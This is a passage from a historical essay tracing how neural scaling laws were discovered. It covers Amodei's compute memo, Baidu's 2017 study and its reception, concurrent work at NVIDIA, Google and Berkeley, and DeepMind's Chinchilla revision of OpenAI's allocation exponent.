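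Amodei's memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", dates from about the same time. OpenAI never published it, but Roose quotes several passages in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*. Amodei argued that most researchers were being too clever, and that intelligent behavior comes mainly from "a large, minimally structured mass of computational capacity" trained in a rich environment toward a suitable target. He compared this to growing a snowflake, which one does by providing enough water vapor and a large enough chamber, setting the temperature and pressure, and waiting, not by assembling splinters of ice. The water vapor stands for compute, the chamber for the number of parameters, and the waiting for the amount of experience.

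The memo's date is somewhat uncertain. Roose and Amodei both give 2017, but in a 2026 interview (*Dario Amodei*, Dwarkesh Podcast), Amodei said that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the memo. OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. Amodei may have meant internal results, since he also remembers his colleague Alec Radford working on the model in 2017. Either way, he wrote the memo well before the 2020 study.

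In the same interview he said that his hypothesis had not changed, and listed seven things that matter: compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, training time, an objective that can keep scaling, and two aspects of numerical stability. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, accepts that this is not "a retcon". The quoted passages mostly support his claim, naming compute, parameters, experience, the training target and normalization. The later list gives more weight to the breadth of the data, a lesson Amodei says came from GPT-2. Neither version includes a formula or a figure for how much a model improves with ten times the compute.

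Roose reports that several early OpenAI employees said the memo changed their minds about scale, and suggests that it may have started the AI race. But the employees were speaking years later, after the memo had become famous. Sutskever, one of the company's most senior researchers, made much the same case in his mid-2017 email, so OpenAI would probably have bet on computing power without the memo.

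### From computing trends to GPT-2

OpenAI published three pieces of work in 2018 and early 2019 that led toward the scaling study.

*AI and Compute*, a May 2018 blog post by Amodei and Danny Hernandez, plotted the compute used in the largest training runs since 2012. It had doubled roughly every three and a half months, increasing about 300,000-fold in total. Amodei and Hernandez thought it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of the day. The plot shows that laboratories were already using more compute, but it doesn't measure how much performance improved as a result.

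In December 2018 Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues published *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, whose work on critical batch sizes the 2020 study reused. Different training examples suggest partly conflicting adjustments to a model, and averaging over more examples helps only while the disagreement is large compared with the average adjustment. The team devised a statistic to measure this during training, and it predicted useful batch sizes ranging from tens of thousands for image recognition to millions for agents playing the video game Dota 2. The paper is the clearest evidence from before 2019 that anyone at OpenAI expected training to follow simple quantitative rules. Three of its authors also worked on the 2020 study.

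GPT-2 followed in February 2019. Radford, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on text from 8 million web pages. They reported that performance improved log-linearly with model capacity across tasks, and that even the largest model still underfitted its training text. A figure in the paper shows perplexity on unseen text falling as model size increases, so readers could see the trend for transformers eleven months before OpenAI published the law. Four points were too few to estimate an exponent well, but they strongly suggested that more would be worth having. Radford and colleagues went no further than describing the trend, as Google's image researchers had done in 2017.

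OpenAI committed money before the scaling study came out. When it set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, it said it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, much of it in computing. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July. Kaplan's team may already have had early results to show colleagues, but the public case for spending rested on GPT-2, game-playing systems and the general argument Sutskever and Amodei had been making since 2017.

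### How the 2020 study began

Kaplan was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University when he began working with OpenAI. In a 2025 talk, he said he had started with what he called dumb questions. Everyone said big data was important, so he wanted to know how big it should be and how much it helped. People had noticed that larger models did better, so he asked how much better. He said the team got lucky and found something far more precise than it had expected.

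Kaplan gave this account later, when he had a broader story to tell. *Scaling Laws and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a set of notes on the talk, describes scaling laws as the key driver of AI progress, ahead of researchers' intelligence. But his account of how the work began fits the documents. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* addresses a similar question, and the 2020 paper opens by describing how loss depends on model size, data and compute, without any claim about general intelligence.

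The 2020 study seems to have taken about a year for a small group that already had the data and the training code. It used an enlarged version of the GPT-2 dataset, and its footnote about the MIT paper implies that the team had finished by about September 2019. If most of the experiments came after GPT-2's release, they took about seven months, but they may have begun earlier, since OpenAI's staff had GPT-2 before the public did. Another well-equipped laboratory could have done the work as fast once somebody asked the question.

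In a 2023 interview, Amodei described himself as the person who would "formalize a lot of these things" over the years. That may be fair for the whole period from the memo to GPT-3, but the 2020 paper is clearer about who did that study. According to its contribution note, Kaplan and McCandlish led the research and Amodei provided guidance throughout.

### Sutton's essay and the sceptics

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published the best-known version of the general argument, "The Bitter Lesson", in March 2019. He argued that over 70 years of research, general methods that use growing computing power had always ended up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommended search and learning because both keep improving as computing power grows.

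Amodei says that his memo made basically the same argument as Sutton's essay a couple of years earlier, but the two men drew different conclusions about language models. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed both, describes Sutton as very sceptical of them because a system with the true core of human learning would not need so much data and so many purpose-built training environments. Sutton's essay is therefore not an early statement of the OpenAI program. He gave no rate of improvement, and a reader could agree with the whole essay and use the computing power for game-playing agents.

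Skeptics objected to different parts of the case for scaling. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (January 2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten concerns, including the need for huge amounts of data, and argued that general intelligence would require other techniques as well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week. He pointed out that people had designed the convolutional networks behind the successes in vision, and had built in the knowledge that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. He also objected to the cost of ever-larger training runs.

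Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, is the most useful witness because he ran one of the few laboratories that could have afforded OpenAI's experiments. He told Wired in December 2019 that deep learning did behave better at larger scale and could handle broader tasks. But the cost of the leading experiments was rising tenfold each year, and he thought the field would soon hit a wall. Despite seeing the benefits of scale, he did not want to spend accordingly. A published curve showing how much each tenfold increase in spending would improve results might have changed his mind or confirmed his view.

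These objections concerned whether a lower loss would amount to intelligence and whether it was worth the cost. They gave no reason to expect the loss to stop falling. Amodei remembers hearing that models could learn syntax but never meaning, or could manage a sentence but never a paragraph. He says he at first assumed the experts were probably right. Such scepticism would not have stopped a group from measuring scaling laws, but it made the measurements seem less important.

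### How the dates move

Amodei's account is the best documented, but it varies. Besides the podcasts, he has discussed the subject with the venture-capital firm a16z and at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

| Interview | What he said about timing |
|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, 2023 | The view formed gradually from 2014 to 2017; GPT-1 convinced him about language |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024 | Real conviction came somewhere between 2014 and 2017 |
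| a16z | The moment that gave him confidence was GPT-2, in 2019 |
| CFR | His group was among the first to recognize scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026 | Same hypothesis since 2017, but in 2019 it was "a 50/50 thing" |

These statements are compatible if they refer to different beliefs. He could have thought by 2017 that scaling up improved results in many fields, seen in 2019 that language models followed a regular trend, and still given even odds that the trend would lead to something like general intelligence. But at the Council on Foreign Relations he used "scaling laws" and "the scaling hypothesis" interchangeably. A listener who does the same can mistake a 2014 hunch about speech networks for an early discovery of the 2020 formulas.

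Hindsight also skews the evidence, because interviewers seek out people whose bets paid off. Gwern's *Scaling hypothesis* describes the view that simple networks become intelligent at sufficient scale as an old one, held by a few pioneers. Researchers who were equally sure in 2017 about something that failed are rarely asked when they came to believe it. Amodei's least flattering recollections therefore deserve extra weight. He told Patel in 2023 that he had been wrong about most things. He also said that in 2020, the year the scaling-law paper he co-wrote came out, he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning might be more efficient than scaling language models further.

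People besides the researchers have a stake in whether Baidu discovered scaling laws before OpenAI, and the argument over it intensified after Amodei's November 2024 interview. The South China Morning Post covered the argument in a report that Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* reposted in altered wording. The report compares his memories of speech recognition work in 2014 with OpenAI's 2020 paper to suggest that Baidu may have explored the idea first. Those memories are weak evidence, since Amodei was describing an informal impression. Baidu's publications are much stronger evidence for its claim, and they include a measured power law for speech in 2015 and the data law for language models in 2017.

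Huxiu's *百度最狠前员工* ("Baidu's fiercest former employee") told a neater version of the story on November 20, 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq at a value of about $1.8 trillion. According to the article, the industry was fixated on algorithms, Amodei saw as a newcomer that scale worked, and his speech experiments were an early form of scaling laws. It also credits Greg Diamos, who had noticed code that Amodei wrote at Stanford, with getting Amodei hired. Diamos's own research did more for Baidu's claim than his part in the hiring. He worked on Deep Speech 2 and co-authored both the 2017 study and the 2019 projections, so Baidu had a continuous line of work on predictable scaling after Amodei left.

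## How the published findings were received and spread before 2020

Diamos and his Baidu colleagues put their study online on December 1, 2017, so any laboratory that wanted to measure the rest of what OpenAI later reported had two years to do it before OpenAI published. Few people used that opportunity. But for estimating how soon scaling laws would have been found without OpenAI, who read the study and where they went to work next matter more than how many people read it.

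### A warm review and a few reposts

Hestness and colleagues released one version of the study as a preprint and seem never to have published it in a journal or at a conference. That probably doesn't explain why it got little attention, since OpenAI's 2020 paper was also only a preprint. Baidu promoted the study with an announcement that began by describing the growth of the world's data and ended by saying the company hoped to start "a broader conversation" about speeding up deep learning. ETF Trends, a website for investors in exchange-traded funds, republished the announcement.

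Discussion of the Baidu study was slow to start. Nathan Benaich, an investor who writes a newsletter about AI, recommended more than a dozen pieces of research from the last quarter of 2017 but left out the Baidu study. He apparently included it in his next issue, which Adrian Colyer credited when he reviewed the study on his blog, The Morning Paper, on March 28, 2018.

Colyer called it "a really wonderful study" that could affect company strategy. He presented the power law mainly as a way to predict the return on collecting more data, and as a reason to compare designs on small datasets before training the best one on a large dataset. He quoted the Baidu team's remark that such curves might help project the compute needed for a given accuracy, but did not discuss it further. His first version said that more data puts a model on an "exponential path of improvement", but after a reader objected,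 he agreed that the sentence made no sense.

KDnuggets, a data-science website, reposted the review that May. Aidoc, which makes software for radiologists, also learned of the study from The Morning Paper and read it as a guide to managing deep-learning projects. A business that needs experts to label its scans benefits from knowing in advance how much its models will improve with more data. Language models learn from unlabelled text, so their developers had more reason to worry about the price of computing.

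OpenAI's blog post on computing trends spread more easily than Baidu's findings. VentureBeat's *Computing power is shaping the future of AI* covered it within a week, in May 2018. The post had one memorable number, a doubling every three and a half months, while Baidu reported a range of exponents.

Citation totals for the Baidu study are a poor guide to its early reception, because many later papers cite it as a forerunner of OpenAI's. Villalobos wrote in 2023 that empirical research on scaling had only recently become widely known and entered practice. But the study's few early citations include important ones by the MIT team in September 2019 and by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI four months later.

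### No known training budget

Baidu's researchers promoted their curves as a planning tool. In a September 2018 talk, *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, Hestness explained how the curves predict the accuracy and training time of models trained on larger datasets. Neither the talk's description nor the 2017 and 2019 papers mention a budget that Baidu had set using the curves.

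No other laboratory is known to have used Baidu's curves to set a training budget before 2020. This is weak evidence that none did, because companies rarely publish how they decide what to spend.

### Larger models in fewer steps

Three of the Baidu researchers went further in early 2018, in a short paper that came close to OpenAI's question about compute. Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos, in *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, measured how many training steps a network needs to get within 1% of its lowest validation loss. They varied the width of word, character and speech networks and trained each on several dataset sizes. Larger networks needed fewer steps, roughly according to

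$$\text{steps} \propto \frac{D^{k_1}}{N^{k_2}}$$

where *D* is the size of the dataset, *N* is the size of the model, and the two exponents depend on the task and the design. Without more parallel hardware, the time per step grows in proportion to *N*, so total training time grows as *N*^(1−*k*₂). The team described the relation between steps and model size as reciprocal, which means that *k*₂ is close to 1 and the total hardly changes. A network ten times larger would then take about as long to train as the small one. This works only up to a point, because beyond a certain size the number of steps stopped falling.

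OpenAI also later reported that larger models need fewer steps to reach a given loss. Ardalani and colleagues expected model size and computing demand to grow faster than datasets, which is closer to OpenAI's view than to Baidu's own formula for model size.

The researchers had trained models of many sizes and recorded how long each took, which is most of what the compute law requires. But they kept each dataset small and fixed, and once a network was large enough, making it larger barely changed its lowest loss. Extra size seemed to speed up training rather than improve accuracy. To get OpenAI's result, they would have had to use plentiful data and find which size gave the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. They urged hardware designers to make it easier to split one model across several chips.

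### Where the authors went

The author lists of later papers, along with a few biographical notes, show where seven of the study's nine authors ended up. By the end of 2019, three of them were working on very large transformers at other companies. Mostofa Patwary was one of six authors on NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM* in September 2019, as were Jared Casper and Bryan Catanzaro, who had both worked on Baidu's Deep Speech 2. Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou were two of the nine authors on the paper that introduced Google's T5 model that October.

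Heewoo Jun joined OpenAI and co-wrote its second major scaling paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, in October 2020. Newsha Ardalani later led a study of scaling laws for recommendation systems at Meta, and Joel Hestness worked on the Cerebras-GPT language models at the chip company Cerebras. Diamos co-founded the AI company Lamini and MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks.

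People also carried ideas from Baidu to OpenAI before the 2017 study existed. In Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), Diamos says the work began when Jesse Engel, a colleague on the speech project, varied all the system's settings and plotted quality against data and model size. Diamos then took over a group of about 40 researchers, who spent roughly a year trying to break the result and could not. He says Amodei "really got it" and took the idea to GPT-2.

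Diamos told this story years later, and he misdates the 2017 paper to 2016. Amodei had left Baidu well before the paper came out, so anything he learned there must have come from the earlier speech work. But two of the ten people who wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper, Amodei and Rewon Child, had worked at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory, so OpenAI's discovery was less independent of Baidu's than the gap between the publications suggests.

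These moves matter because a paper's readers learn the result, but its authors also know how to repeat the experiment, including how to divide the data, how hard to search for good settings, and when a bend in the curve means bad tuning. Narang, Zhou and Patwary had that experience and worked at companies that could afford the models. One of them could have suggested a scaling study without being prompted by a new publication.

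Knowing the method was not enough to produce a scaling law. The T5 paper cited the Baidu study as evidence that larger models trained on more data often do better, but neither it nor the Megatron-LM paper included a scaling law. A company might also have fitted one and kept it private, so knowledge that spread only through hiring could have changed what Google or NVIDIA built without shortening the counterfactual delay.

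### Why so few people acted on it

The small exponents for language must have put some readers off, since a reader comparing language with images would sensibly choose images. When model and data grow together, as in Baidu's work, a word-level language model's loss falls as about *C*^(−0.039), where *C* is compute, so halving the loss would take roughly 46 million times the compute. Halving an image classifier's error would take about 34 times the compute.

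But a percentage drop in loss understates how much a language model improves. Baidu's target for word models was only 26% below the best existing loss, yet reaching it would cut a model's uncertainty about the next word from the equivalent of 29 equally likely choices to 12. The small exponents showed that this would take far more resources, but nobody in 2018 knew which abilities would appear along the way.

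The study's framing made this worse. Baidu's announcement presented the findings as a way to improve products by growing datasets. Six weeks after the preprint, Diamos discussed chips and low-precision arithmetic in TWIML AI's *Accelerating Deep Learning with Mixed Precision Arithmetic with Greg Diamos* (2018). These topics were natural for computer-systems researchers, but discussing them directed the findings toward hardware designers. In the 2024 podcast Diamos calls the result "a repeatable recipe for intelligence", but he also recalls that speech recognizers of the time used language models as little more than a spell check.

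Departures from Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory are a weaker explanation for the silence of 2018. The project had lost a powerful advocate in Andrew Ng, who left Baidu in March 2017, before the study came out. His December 2024 letter, *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, calls his Baidu team's finding "a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws". But the core of the team stayed for a while. A conference program (O'Reilly, 2018) lists Diamos as the laboratory's head of computer systems research that May, and Hestness was still at Baidu in September. The later departures may help explain why Baidu did not train the large model it had planned on paper.

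The lack of a striking demonstration probably mattered most. OpenAI's 2020 paper provides a rough test of this. It came out in January, four months before OpenAI announced the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so it too initially lacked a famous model that demonstrated its findings. Gwern writes that most people, himself included, were surprised that such a large increase in size did not bring diminishing returns. The paper was broader and better supported than Baidu's, yet it had not changed most observers' expectations.

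The comparison is imperfect, because four months is a short time and both GPT-3's new abilities and its loss surprised people. But it suggests that a better paper from Baidu could still have had little effect without a model people could try.

### How outside forecasters read the evidence

In 2018, outsiders trying to predict AI progress could combine Baidu's published measurements of how much error fell with scale with OpenAI's of how fast the largest training runs were growing. Baidu later projected data and model sizes for word models that would together need about 2,300 times the compute. At one doubling every three and a half months, the largest runs would grow by that factor in a little over three years.

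Some forecasters also saw the same trend as a reason for pessimism. It implied almost 11 times as much compute each year, so unless chips got cheaper, a run that cost $1 million in mid-2018 would cost more than $1 billion three years later and over $1 trillion by mid-2024. They concluded that the growth had to stop by about 2025, and that an AI winter would follow if general intelligence had not arrived first. They were right that such a rate could not last, but later estimates put the actual doubling time at about six to ten months. At that slower rate, scaling could continue past the point where the 2018 trend would have had to stop.

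In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (July 2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues used classical theory to make a similar argument about compute. If a model's size grows in proportion to its data, compute grows as the square of the data. If error falls at best with the inverse square root of the data, halving the error takes four times the data and therefore 16 times the compute. They presented this fourth-power relation as a minimum. The exponents Baidu measured imply that halving the error takes much more compute than this, especially for language.

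The Baidu study measured how much more data and how much larger a model it took to reach a lower loss. Forecasters had to judge for themselves how useful a lower loss would be, so someone could accept every number in the study and still expect deep learning to stall.

### Low uptake and rediscovery

Few groups cited Baidu's study, so publishing a data law did not start a race to complete the other four components. Rediscovery could still have been quick, because it needs only one capable group, and two of the groups that cited the study extended its work within about two years. The MIT team published its joint formula 21 months after Baidu's preprint, and OpenAI says it had finished its own work by then.

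The indifference of 2018 is also weak evidence of what would have happened in 2020, because GPT-2 had since made large language models much more interesting and former Baidu researchers had joined companies that were building them. It is better evidence of how long a rediscovered law might have gone unnoticed. If Google or NVIDIA had published an equivalent paper in 2020 without a model like GPT-3 to go with it, the law would have been found with little delay, but it might have taken years to affect what other laboratories built.

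## Comparable work by other groups, 2019 to 2022

Between September 2019 and February 2020, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft each built a language model at least five times larger than any in OpenAI's scaling study. In the same period, *Train Large, Then Compress* (Li, Wallace and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Berkeley, recommended training large models and stopping early, as OpenAI did. None of the four groups published a scaling law. Researchers at Google and DeepMind did so in 2021 and 2022, and DeepMind's result overturned OpenAI's rule for allocating compute. But these researchers had read OpenAI's paper, so their publication dates are not necessarily when they would have found scaling laws independently.

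### Record-size models without a curve

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2019) wanted to train models too big for the memory of one GPU. In *Megatron-LM*, they divided the matrix multiplications inside each transformer layer among up to eight GPUs, and used 512 GPUs to train a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Their training recipe was nearly the same as in OpenAI's scaling study. Both teams followed GPT-2's design, processed about half a million tokens per step, and raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps before gradually lowering it.

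A March 2020 revision of the paper gives results for three model sizes on WikiText-103, which the MIT team had also used. The last column shows the perplexity converted into loss.

| Parameters | Perplexity | Loss (nats per word) |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 19.31 | 2.96 |
| 2.5 billion | 12.76 | 2.55 |
| 8.3 billion | 10.81 | 2.38 |

A straight line fitted to these losses on logarithmic axes has an exponent of 0.070, compared with OpenAI's 0.076. The match is partly luck, because the exponent is 0.077 between the two smaller models and 0.056 between the two larger ones. The team still had most of what it needed for a rough model-size law, but it reported only that larger models reached lower perplexity and did so in fewer steps.

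The NVIDIA paper does not cite the Baidu study that Mostofa Patwary had co-written, MIT's joint formula, or the paper OpenAI had published two months before the revision. Shoeybi and colleagues were writing about how to use many GPUs efficiently, and they trained the three models to show that the effort was worthwhile.

NVIDIA's other experiment used BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. Earlier researchers had found that BERT got worse when they enlarged it beyond 336 million parameters. The NVIDIA team fixed this by moving layer normalization, a step that keeps the numbers passing between layers in a steady range. Perplexity then fell from 1.58 to 1.30 to 1.16 as the model grew from 336 million to 1.3 billion to 3.9 billion parameters. Someone looking for a model-size law with the original design might have wrongly concluded that models stop improving beyond a certain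 size.

In February 2020, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a GPT-2-type model with 17 billion parameters that it had trained with NVIDIA's software. Shoeybi and colleagues cite the model as evidence that accuracy keeps improving with size. Since a model that large takes a long time to prepare, Microsoft had probably committed to it before OpenAI's paper appeared on January 23. Microsoft therefore seems not to have needed a scaling law to justify building a model twice the size of NVIDIA's.

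In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues at Google came closer to studying how to allocate compute. They trained T5 models with up to 11 billion parameters and compared ways to use four times as much compute. They found that a model four times larger was a good use of it, as Li and colleagues at Berkeley later noted. But a comparison at one budget cannot show how the best model size changes as budgets grow. The T5 team also judged its models by scores on language tasks, which tend to improve less smoothly than loss.

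### Half of the allocation rule, from Berkeley

Li and colleagues at Berkeley had much less hardware and asked a more general question. Researchers usually trained a model until it stopped improving, so small models seemed the natural choice for a small budget. The Berkeley team tested whether this was the best use of limited computing time. They trained RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, on 3.4 billion words, with 3 to 24 layers and widths of 256 to 1,536 units. They also trained translation models with 2 to 8 layers on 36 million sentence pairs. A 12-layer network 1,536 units wide has about 340 million parameters by OpenAI's method of counting.

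Larger models needed fewer steps to reach a given error, but each step took longer. The saving in steps usually outweighed the extra time per step, so the best strategy was to train a very large model and stop well before it finished improving. The team measured time on a single GPU, which favors large models because they use the chip more fully. However, selected plots against the number of arithmetic operations led to the same conclusion.

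The study also supports OpenAI's claim about shape, since learning speed on the word-filling task depended mainly on total parameter count and only weakly on depth or width. In translation, however, wide models usually did better than deep ones. When the team cut the RoBERTa dataset to 5% of its size, the largest models lost their speed advantage, and at 1% they overfitted and did worse. Both results are signs of the interaction between model size and data that a joint formula describes.

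The team did not measure how the best model size grows with the budget. It had seen that a best size existed, because its largest translation model took longer to reach a given quality than the next largest. Finding that size at several budgets and fitting a line to the results would have given an exponent for the allocation rule.

The table shows how far each group got.

| Work | Largest model | What the researchers varied | Fitted curve | Components reached |
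|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, September 2019 | 8.3 billion parameters | Model size | None | Data for a rough model-size law |
| T5, October 2019 | 11 billion | Model size and ways of using extra compute | None | The allocation question at one budget |
| Turing-NLG, February 2020 | 17 billion | Only size, relative to NVIDIA's models | None | One more sign that size helps |
| *Train Large, Then Compress*, February 2020 | Several hundred million | Depth, width, batch size and amount of data | None | Weak dependence on shape; the direction of the allocation rule |

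The Berkeley paper appeared about a month after OpenAI's and describes it as concurrent work. That is credible, because a month is very little time to run so many experiments. The team knew some of the same background, since it cites both OpenAI's 2018 work on batch sizes and the early study of training steps by Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos at Baidu. If OpenAI had not published its scaling paper, the advice to train large models briefly would still have appeared about a month later, but without numbers.

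### Google's translation and vision studies

Google researchers published scaling studies of vision and translation in 2021, and both treated the laws for language models as established. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) note that such laws had been studied for language but that nobody knew how vision transformers scale. They varied the size of both models and datasets, measured the relation between error, data and compute, and trained an image classifier with two billion parameters. Google's 2017 image study had reported only a rough trend, so the published laws for language may have led researchers there to look for a more precise relation.

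The influence is clearer in translation. In September 2021, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, began by fitting the existing formula for language models, and it failed. A translation transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Adding layers to one had a different effect from adding them to the other, so the total number of parameters could not predict the loss. The team trained 95 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for the two parts:

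$$L = L_\infty + \frac{k}{N_{\text{enc}}^{\,p}\;N_{\text{dec}}^{\,q}}$$

*N*<sub>enc</sub> and *N*<sub>dec</sub> are the sizes of the encoder and decoder, *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the irreducible error, and *k*, *p* and *q* are fitted constants. The team fitted this formula to models with only the encoder or only the decoder enlarged, then used it to predict the loss of models with both enlarged. The predictions accounted for 99.8% of the variation. The decoder's exponent was larger on every test set, so the decoder should get the larger share of the parameters.

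Two of the findings limit OpenAI's claims. Loss depended on how the model was divided between encoder and decoder, although any reasonably balanced division came close to the best. OpenAI had found only a weak dependence on architecture. The exponent also changed depending on whether the test text had originally been written in the target language, whereas OpenAI had found that changing the test text shifted a model's loss by a roughly constant amount.

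Ghorbani and colleagues had submitted an early version to NeurIPS 2021, so they had results some months before September. They note that a study of the same problem in much smaller translation models had appeared a few weeks before theirs. This was almost certainly a paper by Mitchell Gordon, Kevin Duh and Jared Kaplan. Kaplan had also led OpenAI's study. Both papers came about 20 months after OpenAI's, so neither shows what people would have measured without it.

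*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by several of the same Google researchers, cites Baidu's 2017 study and MIT's formula alongside OpenAI's work in its background section. Researchers at Google therefore knew of the older papers by then, but this doesn't show that those papers alone would have led them to start such a project.

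### DeepMind's correction

OpenAI had advised spending extra compute mostly on larger models. DeepMind, the London-based AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had trained a 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher on 300 billion tokens. In March 2022 its researchers reported that this model was about four times too large for its compute budget. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best allocation in three ways:

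1. They trained each model size for four different lengths of time. For each amount of compute, they then found which run had the lowest loss, and fitted a line to the sizes of the winners.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. Plotting loss against model size gave a valley for every budget, with the best size at the bottom.
3. They fitted one formula to all the final losses and calculated the best allocation from it.

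The best model size grew as *C*^0.50, *C*^0.49 and *C*^0.46, respectively, where *C* is compute, compared with OpenAI's *C*^0.73. By OpenAI's rule, a laboratory with 1,000 times as much compute should make its model 155 times larger and use 6.5 times as much data. If the exponent is 0.50, it should increase model size and data by a factor of 32 each.

The third method uses the sum of a size term, a data term and a floor, which MIT's formula had also had at its core. With the constants DeepMind fitted, it is

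$$L = 1.693 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.3392}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.2849}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For Gopher, the size term is 0.053 nats and the data term 0.221. Most of the avoidable loss came from too little data, so making the model larger still could have removed very little of it. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which take about as much compute, the terms are 0.085 and 0.142. The smaller model gives up 0.032 nats on size and gains 0.079 on data, which lowers the predicted loss from 1.967 to 1.921.

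DeepMind built that smaller model and named it Chinchilla. On MMLU, a test with exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla also beat models as large as 530 billion parameters on most tests, and it cost less to run because it was smaller.

The comparison with Gopher was imperfect, because DeepMind had also changed the optimizer, the tokenizer and the mixture of training texts, and it says that the new optimizer improved results. Hoffmann and colleagues also acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at the largest scale. But their three methods agreed closely, and they reached the same conclusion when they repeated the second on a web dataset and on computer code.

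The third estimate was the weakest. DeepMind gave it an interval of 0.454 to 0.455, which is implausibly narrow for an exponent fitted to about 400 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the data in *Chinchilla Scaling* and questioned the published intervals. The constants from their corrected fit imply an exponent of 0.51, which is closer to the estimates from the other two methods.

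DeepMind agreed with OpenAI that laboratories should stop training large models before they reach their lowest possible loss, which the Berkeley team had also found independently. But DeepMind rejected OpenAI's exponent for how model size should grow with compute.

### Why OpenAI's exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind suspected that OpenAI's learning-rate schedule had skewed its results. OpenAI had set most of its runs to lower the learning rate over about 130 billion tokens, and it used losses from partway through those runs to represent shorter training. The learning rate is still high at that stage, so the loss is higher than in a run planned to end there. They thought this made training on modest amounts of data look less effective than it was. They also pointed out that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

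In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested the explanation by imitating OpenAI's setup and correcting one thing at a time. They used more than 900 training runs and models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The exponents below are for RefinedWeb, a dataset of web pages. OpenAI's 0.73 already included a correction for batch size, so the first row is comparable to the uncorrected exponent, 0.88.

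| Setup | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Imitation of OpenAI's | 0.835 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.706 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimizer tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.497 |

When estimating compute, OpenAI left out the last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. This understated the total by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. OpenAI's warm-up, the period when the learning rate rises from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models should have finished training by about then, but had to continue to get past the warm-up. This made the best amount of data look too large at low compute budgets, so it seemed to grow too slowly as budgets rose. OpenAI's large batches caused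 a similar problem, because the small models got only a few hundred steps of training.

Porian and colleagues found that matching the learning-rate decay to each run barely changed the exponent, which counts against DeepMind's explanation. DeepMind was right that matched schedules lower the loss, and the improvement was substantial and persisted in the larger runs. But it applied to models of all sizes, so it had little effect on which size was best.

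Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song found much of the answer without training anything. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, they start from the fact that embeddings grow more slowly than the rest of a transformer as it gets bigger. If *N* is the number of parameters without embeddings, they estimate the total for DeepMind's models as

$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}$$

When *N* rises a hundredfold from 100,000 to 10 million, the total parameter count rises only about ninefold, from 2.3 million to 20.2 million. If the best amount of data grows in proportion to the total, as DeepMind found, data also rises about ninefold, and compute calculated without embeddings rises about 880-fold. A hundredfold increase in *N* over an 880-fold increase in compute gives an apparent exponent of 0.68, although the exponent for the total is 0.50. Pearce and Song did the full calculation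 over OpenAI's range of model sizes and got 0.74 to 0.78. As a check, they then trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each and got an exponent of 0.74 without embeddings and 0.49 with them.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to counting, whereas counting accounts for a little over a third of the fall in the table above. Much of this difference arises because the two analyses start from different figures. Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, a figure from which OpenAI's correction for batch size had already removed some of the error due to poor tuning. Porian and colleagues began with the larger, uncorrected gap.

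Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count put models of different depths on a single line in OpenAI's model-size law, but it distorted OpenAI's allocation rule at small scale. Google's translation team then followed this practice, calling it "the convention in this literature".

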